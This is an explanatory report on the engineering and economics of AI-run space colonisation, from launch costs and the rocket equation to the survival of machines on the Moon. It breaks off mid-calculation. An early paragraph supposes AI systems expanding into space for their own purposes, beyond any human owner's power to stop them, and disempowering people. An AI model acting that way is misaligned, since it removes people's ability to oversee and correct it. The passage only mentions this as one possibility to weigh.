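# Could AI systems colonise space? The engineering, the economics and the timescales

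## What would it mean for AI systems to colonise space?

If AI systems colonised space, machines would mine the Moon and the asteroids, collect sunlight, build more machines from what they mined and, in the most ambitious proposals, do the same around other stars. Space colonisation usually means people living away from Earth, in domes on Mars or rotating habitats in orbit, but here nobody would have to. Ivliev (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a human colony needs life support, medicine, heavy shielding and some way of governing itself, while a machine "seed" can be small and slow and can lie dormant for long periods, and many copies can fail as long as a few work.

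AI systems colonising space could mean that a company or government owns the robots and runs them through AI that follows its instructions, or that AI systems act for purposes of their own, with no human owner able to stop them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, discusses both countries or companies that grab resources beyond Earth and outgrow every rival without using force, and AI systems that disempower people. Most of the engineering is the same in either case, because a smelter on the Moon needs the same ore and power whoever gives the orders. The cases differ in who would want to colonise space and who could prevent it.

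### Three outcomes

People who argue about this often have different end states in mind, and three are worth keeping apart.

Earth-dependent robotic industry means machines that work in space but rely on Earth for parts, computer chips or direction. Satellites are a simple example. A lunar plant that made thousands of solar panels would still be Earth-dependent if its chips came from Earth, or if it couldn't keep running without instructions from engineers or AI data centres there.

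Self-sustaining machine industry can repair and enlarge itself with no supplies from Earth. It would keep growing if every launch stopped, whereas an industry that depended on Earth would wear out, perhaps slowly. Ivliev's threshold, "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", is somewhat looser, since it requires an industrial system that extends itself with limited biological intervention and does not rule out some imports.

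The boundary between these two is gradual. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a lunar industry that develops over several generations. At first, people on Earth ship the machines up fully assembled and steer them by remote control. A few generations later, the industry makes its own circuit boards and casings and imports only the chips. Then it builds the lithography machines that print chips, and then the chips. It makes everything locally, under nearly full autonomy, only in the sixth generation. Closure is the share of a factory's own mass, parts or information that it can supply from local material and work, and Metzger and colleagues call the ability to make everything locally full closure.

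Interstellar spread means that machines reach other stars, build there, and send out more machines. A probe that only flies past a star and radios back pictures does not count. Interstellar spread would require industry that is self-sustaining or close to it, because resupply from home would be infeasible. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light-years away, so even getting an answer to a question sent home would take over eight years. Machines could, however, build self-sustaining industry throughout the Solar System without ever leaving it.

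### Where the idea came from

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began studying self-reproducing machines. In his scheme, a machine reads a tape of instructions, assembles a duplicate body from a surrounding "sea" of spare parts, and then copies the tape into the duplicate. Because the tape is copied, it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which answers a standard objection that self-reproduction would require an infinite regress of descriptions. Von Neumann later gave a rigorous version on a checkerboard of simple computing cells. His scheme assumed a free supply of ready-made parts, which a real factory would have to make. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an old technological civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors, now called a Dyson swarm. In the 1970s another physicist, Gerard O'Neill, proposed that people build habitats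 and industry in orbit from lunar material. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) applied von Neumann's logic to the Moon, describing a 100-ton "seed" factory that would grow by using local resources.

Nobody carried out the scheme. O'Neill had estimated that an orbiting colony would pay only with more than 10,000 people to do the manufacturing. Metzger and colleagues revived the scheme by giving those jobs to robots, which cut their estimate of the landed mass to as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years. AI then began to automate skilled work on Earth, which made a robot workforce seem more plausible. Forethought argues that once AI and dexterous robots can replace nearly all skilled human labour, industry could double in size many times without waiting for more human workers. Companies have adopted the vocabulary too. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, said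 in February 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot would be the first von Neumann machine, and by June was describing self-replicating spacecraft, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (2026). SpaceX also unveiled a satellite for computing in orbit that month, ahead of a filing for up to a million of them. Ivliev, who is sympathetic, describes such targets as commercial ambitions, not validated engineering.

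### What "realistic" has to mean

Whether AI systems could colonise space depends on four questions: whether the laws of physics allow it, whether anyone could build the technology, whether they could afford to, and whether they would choose to. Even if the answer to all four is yes, whether the result would be good is a separate question.

| | Allowed by physics | Buildable | Affordable | Likely to be chosen |
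|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-dependent robotic industry | Satellites already show that it is | Robots can mine, assemble and repair with help from Earth | Its products repay launches and replacements, year after year | Somebody expects a better return than from the same work on the ground |
| Self-sustaining machine industry | No known law forbids it, and life on Earth does something similar | Closure becomes complete, chips included | Somebody can pay for the development and the seed before growth takes over | Somebody wants industry that no longer needs Earth, and others let it happen |
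| Interstellar spread | Travel slower than light is enough | A seed survives the trip, slows down on arrival and builds from unfamiliar rock | The sender can spare the energy and the hardware | The sender accepts a wait of decades or much longer |

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, criticises how people usually handle the "buildable" column. It targets the claim that a vast population of superhuman AIs would produce near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Such forecasts rest on a view about how good the AI will be, but hardly ever on one about how hard the spacecraft would be to build. The paper recommends picking one technology, defining it concretely, fixing some assumptions about the AI (how many workers, how fast, with what robots) and then estimating the time or resources needed.

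This is a version of exploratory engineering, working out a detailed path to a machine nobody can yet build. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, for example, showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples, and a record that included the failures might look worse. Even a successful exercise shows only that a path exists, not that anyone will take it. Nobody has wanted to build a city of a million people on the Antarctic ice sheet, although physics allows it and a rich country could probably do it.

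### Getting off a planet

Spacecraft designers measure a journey by its delta-v, the total change of speed the craft must make. Distance matters much less, because a craft coasts for free once it is moving. Delta-v sets the propellant bill through the rocket equation, given here in the notation of the FAA's *Rockets and Launch Vehicles*, a teaching text from the US aviation regulator:

Δv = C × ln(initial mass ÷ final mass)

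C is the exhaust speed and ln is the natural logarithm. Rearranged, the equation gives the initial mass as the final mass multiplied by e^(Δv ÷ C). Each extra kilometre per second of Δv multiplies the mass needed at lift-off, because the rocket must also lift the propellant it will burn later.

The FAA gives 3 km/s as the exhaust speed of typical chemical rockets. Reaching low orbit from the Earth's surface takes about 9.4 km/s, of which 7.8 is orbital speed and the rest offsets losses to gravity and air drag. The ratio of launch mass to final mass is therefore e^(9.4 ÷ 3), or about 23, so each tonne that arrives in orbit, including tanks and engines, needs about 22 tonnes of propellant. Escaping from the Moon takes about 2.4 km/s, which lowers the ratio to e^(2.4 ÷ 3), or about 2.2, and the propellant to about 1.2 tonnes for each departing tonne.

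Three km/s is a fairly low exhaust velocity. The best hydrogen engines reach about 4.4 km/s, which lowers the ratios to roughly 8.5 for the Earth and 1.7 for the Moon. The Earth ratio agrees with the astronaut Don Pettit's figures for a real rocket in *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, where propellant is 85 to 90 percent of the mass at launch and useful payload is less than 2 percent. Pettit concludes that outposts will never thrive if everything has to come from Earth.

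This makes building on the Moon attractive. In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, Kovac reports that Musk told investors in August 2026 that largely robotic lunar factories would arrive "faster than you think". Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, told Kovac that the idea made economic sense because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch. Propellant is in fact cheap compared with the huge rocket that holds and burns it, so the saving would come mainly from using a launcher on the Moon, which could be far smaller. Because the Moon has no air, the launcher might not need to be a rocket at all: a mass driver, which is an electromagnetic track, could throw cargo off the surface.

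None of this helps with the first delivery. Going from low Earth orbit to the lunar surface takes another 5.9 km/s or so, for a total of about 15.3 km/s from the ground. Even with the better engines, each tonne landed on the Moon requires a launch mass of more than 30 tonnes on Earth. Much of the argument therefore concerns the mass of the seed, the equipment that must arrive before local growth can begin.

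### How much sunlight there is

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The Earth intercepts 1.75 × 10^17 watts of that, a little under one part in two billion, according to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*. (Forethought gives the Earth's share as "two-billionths", which is more than four times too high.) Human energy use is roughly 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

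A surface facing the Sun at the Earth's distance receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory. The average over the whole planet, measured at the top of the atmosphere, is 340 watts per square metre, because half the planet is in darkness and most of the rest receives sunlight at an angle. A square kilometre of collector facing the Sun in constant sunlight would receive about 1.36 gigawatts. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar cells convert only a fraction of the sunlight into electricity.

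### Doublings

An industry that builds more of itself grows by multiplication, and two lines of arithmetic cover most forecasts of it:

doublings needed = log2(final size ÷ seed size)

finish date = start date + doublings × doubling time

Suppose a 100-tonne seed starts work on the Moon in 2040 and the goal is 100 million tonnes of machinery. That is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. The industry would reach the goal in 2060 if it doubled every year, and in 2140 if it doubled every five years.

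Mistakes about the size of the seed or the goal have a relatively small effect on the estimate. A seed ten times smaller adds 3.3 doublings, and a goal a thousand times larger adds ten. A mistake about the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, and a mistake about the start date shifts the finish date by the same amount.

The same calculation applies to energy. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that collectors in space could capture about a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth. An increase of that size takes about 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. At 3 percent annual growth, which gives a doubling about every 23 years, it would take roughly 700 years.

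Both lines are based on a fixed doubling time, which isn't guaranteed. They also don't apply to interstellar spread once travel time becomes the main limit, because a frontier moving outward at constant speed encloses a volume that grows with the cube of time, which is eventually far slower than any steady doubling.

They also assume full closure. Suppose the industry in the example makes 99 percent of its own mass and imports the rest from Earth. Once it reaches 100 million tonnes, its next three doublings need imports of one million, two million and four million tonnes. Musk has talked of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, eventually carrying 10 million tons a year to orbit. By the rocket equation, at most about 2.6 million tons of that could be landed on the Moon, so an industry doubling every year would need more than Starship could deliver for the third of these doublings.

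## What can machines do in space that people cannot, and what still breaks them?

Each tonne landed on the Moon takes more than 30 tonnes on the launch pad, so a mission saves most by carrying less. Human crews make that difficult because each person consumes about five kilograms of oxygen, food and drinking water a day, or nearly two tonnes a year before recycling. They also need a pressurised cabin, radiation shielding, exercise machines to slow the loss of bone and muscle, and propellant for the return trip, which must be either landed on the Moon or made there. A robot needs power and a tolerable temperature, but it doesn't need a return trip.

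Machines can also stay dormant for years. NASA's New Horizons probe spent 1,873 days of its flight to Pluto in hibernation and worked when it arrived. People are also more willing to lose machines than human crews. In Conversations with Tyler's *Andy Weir on the Economics of Sci-Fi and Space*, the novelist explained why a mining colony makes no sense as a setting for human characters, and remarked that people mind when humans die but are "not that upset when robots die."

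### How much mass a machine saves

*Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) compares the mass needed to send a person to another star with the mass of a computer that could match a human brain. Hein uses estimates of about 100 tonnes per traveller. The computer, built with 2050 hardware and assuming the brain performs 10^20 operations per second, would weigh 40 tonnes. It would also draw about 100 megawatts, which would require 100 tonnes of solar cells and 100 tonnes of radiators. Another 20 tonnes of other equipment would bring the total to 260 tonnes, still more than the mass needed per traveller. Hein estimates that the machine would become the lighter option between 2050 and 2060, assuming computing power per kilogram keeps doubling about every two years.

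The brain figure matters most here, and it's very uncertain, with other estimates several orders of magnitude lower. A language model with a trillion parameters already runs on one or two servers that together weigh a few hundred kilograms. If a model like that could run a mission, machines would have had the advantage over people long ago. If a mission really needs 10^20 operations per second, today's hardware is still far too heavy. A rack of the AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2024 weighs about 1.4 tonnes, draws about 120 kilowatts and performs roughly 1.8 × 10^17 low-precision operations per second. The mission would need some 560 racks weighing about 760 tonnes, not counting solar cells or radiators.

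Comparing one computer with one traveller also favours the traveller. Hein cites an estimate that an interstellar colony needs at least 20,000 people, or two million tonnes at 100 tonnes each, whereas one computer can run many copies of a program in turn. However, Hein expects the computer to need constant repair and lists no separate mass for spare parts or repair robots. A later paper by Hein and the novelist Stephen Baxter, described by Centauri Dreams, extends the same trend to 2090 and reaches a payload of about one kilogram. That result depends almost entirely on the trend continuing.

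### Which objections to space settlement still apply

*A City on Mars* (2023), by the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, is probably the best-known sceptical book on settling space. Much of it covers what low gravity and radiation do to human bodies, how to recycle air and water, how people would cope psychologically, and whether anyone could safely conceive and raise a child away from Earth. These objections don't apply to machines, and neither do the everyday dangers that Zach Weinersmith described on the podcast 80,000 Hours. For example, a settler on Mars couldn't rush outside to save a dying friend, because spacesuits work at low pressure and anyone who puts one on without first breathing oxygen for a while will get the bends.

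Objections about cost, supply and law still apply to machines. Reaching low orbit has become cheaper, but *A City on Mars* argues, according to Kirkus Reviews, that this saving does not extend to moving cargo to the Moon or Mars. Weinersmith doubts that settlers would make their own computer chips, since this takes a world economy of billions of people and chips are light enough to ship from Earth. Refining often relies on gravity, which asteroids barely have. The Weinersmiths also point out in Living on Earth's *A City on Mars and the Perils of Settling Space (Cont'd)* (2026) that the Moon has few prime sites. Two governments could quarrel over a crater rim whether they sent people or machines. Foust's review, also titled *A City on Mars*, accepts the biological problems but finds it hard to believe that settlement would start conflicts.

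Zach Weinersmith estimates that a Mars settlement would need around a million people, and perhaps far more, to survive after losing contact with Earth. That number reflects both the need to sustain a human population and the work of supplying it. Machines have no minimum breeding population, but they would still have to do all the work that those people would have done. Once one copy of an AI system has learned a skill, the skill can be copied to others almost for free, but they would still need equipment such as furnaces, lathes and chemical plants to use it.

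### Why distance demands autonomy

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so the delay depends only on distance. The last column of this table is for a hypothetical fiddly repair in which a robot sends a picture, waits for an instruction and acts on it, 500 times in a row, with unbroken contact.

| Destination | One-way delay | Question and answer | Repair with 500 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
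| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | About 20 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | 2 to 15 days |
| Main asteroid belt | 10 to 35 minutes | 20 to 70 minutes | 7 to 24 days |

Real missions are slower, because controllers usually send a Mars rover a new plan about once a day at best. In 1973, Soviet operators on Earth used television to drive the Lunokhod 2 rover 39 kilometres across the Moon in about four months. NASA's Opportunity rover took about ten years to drive that far on Mars.

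A lunar factory could therefore rely on people, or on AI running in data centres on Earth, for everything except fast reactions. This is a large advantage for Earth-dependent robotic industry, because the heaviest and most delicate computers can stay on Earth. Robots in the asteroid belt would have to handle any problem that needed a response within an hour, and robots around another star would have to work without any help from Earth.

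### What AI has done on real missions

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, is the best evidence so far of what machines can do in space. In October 2026 it broke Opportunity's distance record, having driven 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years (Cowing, 2026, *Perseverance Mars Rover Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*). Opportunity took almost 15 years to set that record. Perseverance's AutoNav software photographs the ground as the rover drives, builds a 3D map of hazards and steers between waypoints that planners on Earth have chosen. NASA says the rover used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 percent of the distance, compared with about 5 percent for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit.

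The rover had less freedom than the 90 percent figure suggests. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, through December 2025, Perseverance drove 75 percent of its distance in the mode that lets it steer around obstacles and 23 percent following a path sent from Earth. The 90 percent probably includes stretches where the software mapped the ground without choosing the route.

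Perseverance also adjusts its own schedule. Before October 2023, a team on Earth fixed the time of each activity in advance, which wasted time and energy whenever a task finished early. Since then, software on the rover has adjusted the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). This raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

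In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model, planned two of the Perseverance rover's drives on Mars. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude orbital images and slope data, and Claude identified bedrock, boulders and sand ripples and plotted a path of waypoints between them. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude ran on Earth, so it saved human planners some work but did not shorten the communication delay between Earth and Mars.

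Perseverance's robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers, who spend much of their time on situations the software can't handle. Late in 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that its cameras had nothing to track. That stretch caused 42 percent of the mission's tracking failures. To get the rover across, the planners switched off the usual safety response and had it confirm its progress only once every 20 metres, because they knew it could still dig itself out after spinning its wheels for that distance. In January 2024, NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had lost track of its motion over similarly bland sand and broken its rotor blades on landing.

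A human planner found the way across by combining knowledge of the wheels, the soil and the reason for the safety rule. Current AI models may well be able to reason like that, but nobody has yet tested this by putting one in charge of a rover. Perseverance still depends on Earth, and its operations stopped for twelve days when wildfires closed the laboratory in January 2025.

### Robot hands

Robots in space are good at jobs their designers planned for. By late December 2025 Perseverance had sealed 31 sample tubes, 25 of them holding cores it had drilled from rock. Ground controllers have used Dextre, a two-armed robot on the International Space Station, to replace electrical boxes built with suitable handles and bolts. In 2026 a robot assembled part of an antenna in orbit, which *A robot just built a structure autonomously in space* (Howell, 2026) describes as the first autonomous construction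 there.

Heavy repair is still mostly a job for people. In May 2026 a wrist joint failed on the space station's main robot arm. This was close to the ideal case for robotic repair, because the arm's designers had built it from replaceable segments and a spare was already on board (Howell, 2026, *The critical robot arm on the ISS isn't working properly*). Even so, two astronauts went outside on 30 June to replace the 200-pound joint, and mission control congratulated them on a tough installation (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *Astronauts ‘operate’ on space station’s broken robot arm*). NASA's work on dexterous robots still involves remote control. A photograph in *Reliable Robots* (Grimm, 2026) shows a humanoid lifting a duffel bag while a man in a virtual-reality headset apparently steers it.

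Agencies are cautious with expensive hardware, so the newest robots could probably do more than this record shows. But a factory needs repairs when parts break in ways nobody planned for, and no robot has demonstrated such repairs in space.

### Radiation

Radiation damages electronics in three main ways. The first is a slow build-up of charge. Charged particles knock electrons loose in a chip's insulating layers, some of the charge stays trapped, and over the years the transistors leak current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in grays (joules absorbed per kilogram). China's Chang'e-4 lander recorded about 13 micrograys an hour on the Moon, or a little over 0.1 grays a year. Many ordinary chips keep working up to 50 grays or more, which would take centuries to accumulate at that rate. But a large solar storm can deliver many years' worth in a day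 or two, and in parts of the belts of trapped particles around the Earth, a chip behind a few millimetres of aluminium absorbs a hundred grays or more a year.

The second kind of damage comes from single particles and can happen on the first day. In a single-event upset, a cosmic ray leaves a trail of charge through a memory cell and flips a 1 to a 0 or the reverse. This corrupts the data but doesn't harm the hardware. In a latch-up, the third kind, the particle switches on an unintended path through the chip from the power supply to ground. A large current flows until something cuts the power, and if that takes too long the chip burns out.

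Shielding works well against the slower particles from solar storms but poorly against cosmic rays, which can pass through thin metal and produce showers of new particles. The Earth's atmosphere shields each square metre of ground with about ten tonnes of air. The same mass of regolith, the loose dust and rock that covers the Moon, would be about six metres deep, which is practical for a buried computer room but not for a digger.

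Adding eight error-correction bits to every 64 bits of memory is enough to repair any single flipped bit and to detect two. Designers can also run three computers and accept the majority answer. If each computer independently gets a step wrong one time in a thousand, at least two of them will be wrong about three times in a million, but this requires triple the hardware and power. Voting doesn't help with latch-up, which needs a circuit that detects the current surge and cuts the power quickly.

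The Perseverance rover has tested an ordinary chip on Mars. Besides its radiation-hardened main computers, it carries a commercial Snapdragon processor that is more than 20 times faster but has neither hardened memory nor error correction. Maimone and colleagues report that at least 46 bits in its two gigabytes of memory are weak, meaning that they drop from 1 to 0 within seconds. The engineers wrote software that avoids the bad areas of memory, runs each calculation more than once and accepts an answer only when two runs agree. In February 2026 the chip used this method to work out the rover's position from a map made from orbit. The first attempt failed on a memory error and the next two agreed. This is encouraging for the use of cheap, fast AI chips in space, but the rover has time to repeat a calculation, and a controller catching a falling load would not.

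### Heat

People think of space as cold, but a vacuum is an excellent insulator. A computer on Earth hands its heat to air or water. In space it can only radiate the heat away, unless it is bolted to something colder or boils off a coolant that it will never get back. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

power = ε × σ × area × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and is about 0.9 for a good radiator coating.

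A 120-kilowatt rack of AI chips could shed its heat through a flat radiator at 60 °C (333 K). Each square metre of panel has two faces, so it radiates 2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 333⁴, or about 1,255 watts.

panel area = 120,000 ÷ 1,255 ≈ 96 square metres

So a single rack needs a panel of roughly 100 square metres if the panel absorbs no sunlight. If one face pointed at the Sun and its white paint absorbed 20 percent of the light, the area would rise to about 120 square metres. If dust or age darkened the paint until it absorbed 60 percent, the area would rise to about 270 square metres. Designers therefore try to keep radiators edge-on to the Sun.

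The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the same 120 kilowatts needs about 160 square metres at 20 °C but only 11 at 300 °C. A smelter can shed its waste heat through a small, hot radiator, but chips have to stay cool and so need a large one. At 60 °C, the 100 megawatts from Hein's probe would need about 80,000 square metres of panel. To fit within Hein's 100 tonnes, each square metre, including coolant and pipes, could weigh only 1.25 kilograms, about as much as aluminium sheet half a millimetre thick. A hotter radiator would be smaller, but then the chips would have to run hot too, or the probe would have to use power for heat pumps.

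On the Moon, radiators would also absorb heat from the ground. At noon on the equator the ground reaches about 120 °C, and a vertical radiator panel at 60 °C would absorb roughly nine-tenths as much heat from it as the panel gave off. A radiator there would have to lie flat, with insulation underneath and shade from the Sun. Near the poles the ground stays much cooler.

### Dust

Lunar dust is sharp because no wind or water has rounded its grains, and many of them are finer than flour. Ultraviolet light knocks electrons out of the grains by day and particles from the Sun add electrons at night, and the resulting electric charge makes the dust cling to whatever touches it. On the Apollo missions, dust scratched visors, wore through layers of gloves, jammed fittings and coated the radiators of the lunar rover's batteries, which overheated.

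On Mars, dust has ended missions by cutting off power. The solar panels of NASA's InSight lander produced about 5,000 watt-hours a day after it landed in 2018 but only about 500 by the spring of 2022, and the lander stopped communicating that December. A dust storm ended the Opportunity rover's mission in 2018, after years in which the wind had occasionally cleaned its panels. The Moon has no wind to clean panels. In March 2025, NASA successfully tested one remedy there, a grid of electrodes that pushes charged grains off a surface. It can protect a window or a radiator, but a digger's joints still need seals.

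### The lunar night

Night lasts about 354 hours, nearly 15 Earth days, over most of the Moon, and the surface temperature falls below −170 °C. Batteries freeze, solder joints crack as materials shrink by different amounts, and solar panels produce no power.

The batteries needed to work through the 354-hour lunar night would be very heavy. Supplying one kilowatt for that long takes 354 kilowatt-hours, or about 1.8 tonnes of batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. The 120-kilowatt rack would need about 212 tonnes, which means more than 6,000 tonnes on the launch pad. A lunar industry would instead have to use nuclear power, shut down for half of each month, or crowd onto the few polar ridges where the Sun hardly sets, which the Weinersmiths expect people to fight over.

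Even a machine that shuts down has to stay warm enough to restart. India's Chandrayaan-3 lander and rover worked for one lunar day in 2023 and did not respond after their first night. Japan's SLIM lander survived three nights in 2024 without equipment to keep it warm overnight. China's Yutu-2 rover, which carries small radioactive heaters, kept driving for about five years.

### Lubricants and wear

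Ordinary oil slowly evaporates in a vacuum and can settle on lenses. Graphite, a common dry lubricant, needs moisture from the air to be slippery. Bare metal surfaces can weld together when they rub, because there is no oxygen to rebuild the thin oxide layer that normally separates them. Spacecraft use low-evaporation greases, which stiffen in the cold, or dry coatings such as molybdenum disulfide, which eventually rub off. In 1991 the main antenna of NASA's Galileo probe stuck partly open on the way to Jupiter. Engineers concluded that the dry lubricant had worn off some of the antenna's ribs during truck journeys across the United States.

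The rovers have lasted so long that good engineering seems to have overcome these problems. NASA planned for Opportunity to last 90 Martian days, and it lasted 5,111. Engineers designed Perseverance to drive 20 kilometres and tested its motors to 40. They have since tested motors of the same type to 150 kilometres so that they can certify the rover for 100.

A factory would wear out its machines much faster, though. The driving times that Maimone and colleagues list for Perseverance add up to about 467 hours in nearly five years. A machine running around the clock would reach that total in less than three weeks.

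The rovers also last because their operators work around faults without replacing parts. When the focusing mechanism failed on one of Perseverance's instruments in January 2024, the operators began focusing it by positioning the whole arm to within half a millimetre. When they learned that the brakes were wearing faster than expected, they changed the order in which the brakes and motors switch on. Spirit drove for years with a dead front wheel, but it sank into soft soil in 2009 and never got out. R&D World cites that accident as one reason NASA still checks every route so carefully.

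Opportunity's record also leaves out the machines that never started work. Fourteen robotic missions set out to land on the Moon between January 2019 and June 2025. Five touched down upright and worked, three landed but tipped over, and six crashed or never got there. Experience clearly helps, since all three Chinese landers in that group succeeded while most of the failures were first or second attempts by newcomers. Even if each lander has a 90 percent chance of arriving intact, a seed factory that needs ten of them has only about a 35 percent chance of arriving complete, so the sender has to pay for duplicates of anything the factory can't start without.

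## How much does it cost to reach space, and what could pay for it?

Whether a sender can afford duplicates depends partly on launch prices, which have fallen a long way since the Space Shuttle. According to *The $1.8 Trillion Question* (Sathiaseelan, 2026), a Shuttle flight cost about $1.5 billion and could carry 27,500 kilograms to low Earth orbit, or about $54,500 a kilogram. SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs about $2,720 a kilogram, roughly a twentieth as much.

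The Shuttle figure is what NASA spent, but the Falcon 9 figure is a list price. It also assumes a full load of about 23 tonnes, which the rocket can lift only if SpaceX discards the booster. If SpaceX recovers the booster, the maximum load is about 17.5 tonnes. At the current list price of $74 million, a customer who filled that capacity would pay about $4,200 a kilogram.

SpaceX itself pays much less. The investment newsletter longyield estimates that one more flight of a well-used booster costs the company under $28 million, or about $1,600 a kilogram, not counting factories and development. Despite this saving, the price to customers has hardly changed, after inflation, from the $62 million or so that SpaceX listed before it first reused a booster in 2017. A launch company that wanted to build industry in space would therefore have a large cost advantage over anyone who had to buy launches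 from it.

### What Starship has done so far

SpaceX wants to reuse both parts of Starship, the Super Heavy booster and the upper stage. Starship first reached orbit on its 14th test flight, on 28 September 2026. It released 26 Starlink internet satellites, but an engine had shut down early on the way up and SpaceX cut the mission short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026).

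Flight 15 took off on 13 November with another 26 satellites. The next day, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning upper stage for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). The booster came down in the sea after a low-fuel alarm. SpaceX has caught boosters on three earlier flights and has twice reflown one, but it has yet to refly either stage quickly (Wall, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, 2026).

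The current version of Starship should carry 100 tonnes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market flotation. The company expects to fit up to 60 of the new satellites on one flight. If 60 of them weigh 100 tonnes, the 26 on each flight weighed about 43 tonnes, which is more than twice a normal Falcon 9 load but less than half of Starship's intended load.

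### A million tonnes a year

Kovac reports that Musk told investors in August 2026 that Starship would one day launch "over one million tons" a year. SpaceX had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total by the end of March 2026, so it would have to launch about 135 times that much every year.

flights per year = 1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

flights per day = 10,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 27

That is a launch every 53 minutes, which matches Musk's target of 10,000 launches a year by 2030. In May 2025 the FAA raised its limit for SpaceX's Texas site to 25 Starship launches a year, fewer than that target would require in a day.

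Propellant supply probably wouldn't limit launches. Each flight burns roughly 5,200 tonnes, a little over 1,100 of it liquid methane and the rest liquid oxygen. Ten thousand flights would need about 11 million tonnes of methane, less than half a percent of the world's annual natural gas production, and about 41 million tonnes of oxygen. At roughly 0.6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, making the oxygen would take the output of about three large nuclear reactors for a year.

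The size of the fleet depends on how soon each vehicle can fly again:

vehicles needed = flights per day × days between flights

The upper stage on Flight 15 spent almost a day in orbit. If each upper stage then spent a day on the ground before flying again, SpaceX would need about 55 of them. In March 2025 a Falcon 9 booster flew again after nine days, a record at the time. If upper stages needed nine days on the ground, SpaceX would need about 270.

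Wear matters more, because it determines how many vehicles SpaceX must build. If each vehicle lasts 100 flights, SpaceX must build 100 boosters and 100 upper stages a year, or about two of each a week, but if each lasts ten, it must build nearly three of each a day. Launching the million tonnes therefore depends heavily on how many times an upper stage and its heat shield can survive re-entry, and SpaceX has not yet flown an upper stage twice.

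The 2030 date is much harder to believe than the tonnage. Starship flew about once every two months in the second half of 2026. Going from that rate of six flights a year to 10,000 by 2030 would take almost 11 doublings, or one about every four months. Falcon launches grew from about 26 in 2020 to about 165 in 2025, doubling every two years or a little less, and at that pace Starship would reach 10,000 a year in the mid-2040s. Musk, however, expects daily flights in 2027, according to Aviation Week's *Elon Musk Sees SpaceX Achieving Daily Starship Flights In 2027*.

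### How cheap could a launch get?

A kilogram in low orbit has about 33 megajoules more energy than one on the ground, mostly because of its speed. That is about nine kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs roughly a dollar. Rockets use far more energy than that. Starship, for example, burns methane containing about 565 megajoules for every kilogram of cargo. Its propellant costs perhaps $1 million a flight, or $10 per kilogram of cargo.

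Launch costs also include the vehicle. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives the company's target as $10 to $100 a kilogram, assuming a vehicle that costs about $90 million flies 100 times. The vehicle then adds $9 a kilogram, and propellant brings the total to $19 before staff, launch pads or repairs, so this version of Starship can't reach $10. Reaching $100 looks achievable if reuse works well. If it doesn't, the satellite analyst Tim Farrar estimates that a launch may cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 a kilogram, according to *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026).

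Landing on the Moon costs several times more because Starship arrives in orbit with nearly empty tanks. Suppose the upper stage weighs 130 tonnes empty, carries 100 tonnes of cargo and has an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s. The rocket equation gives the propellant it needs for the 5.9 km/s to the lunar surface:

propellant = 230 × (e^(5.9 ÷ 3.7) − 1) ≈ 900 tonnes

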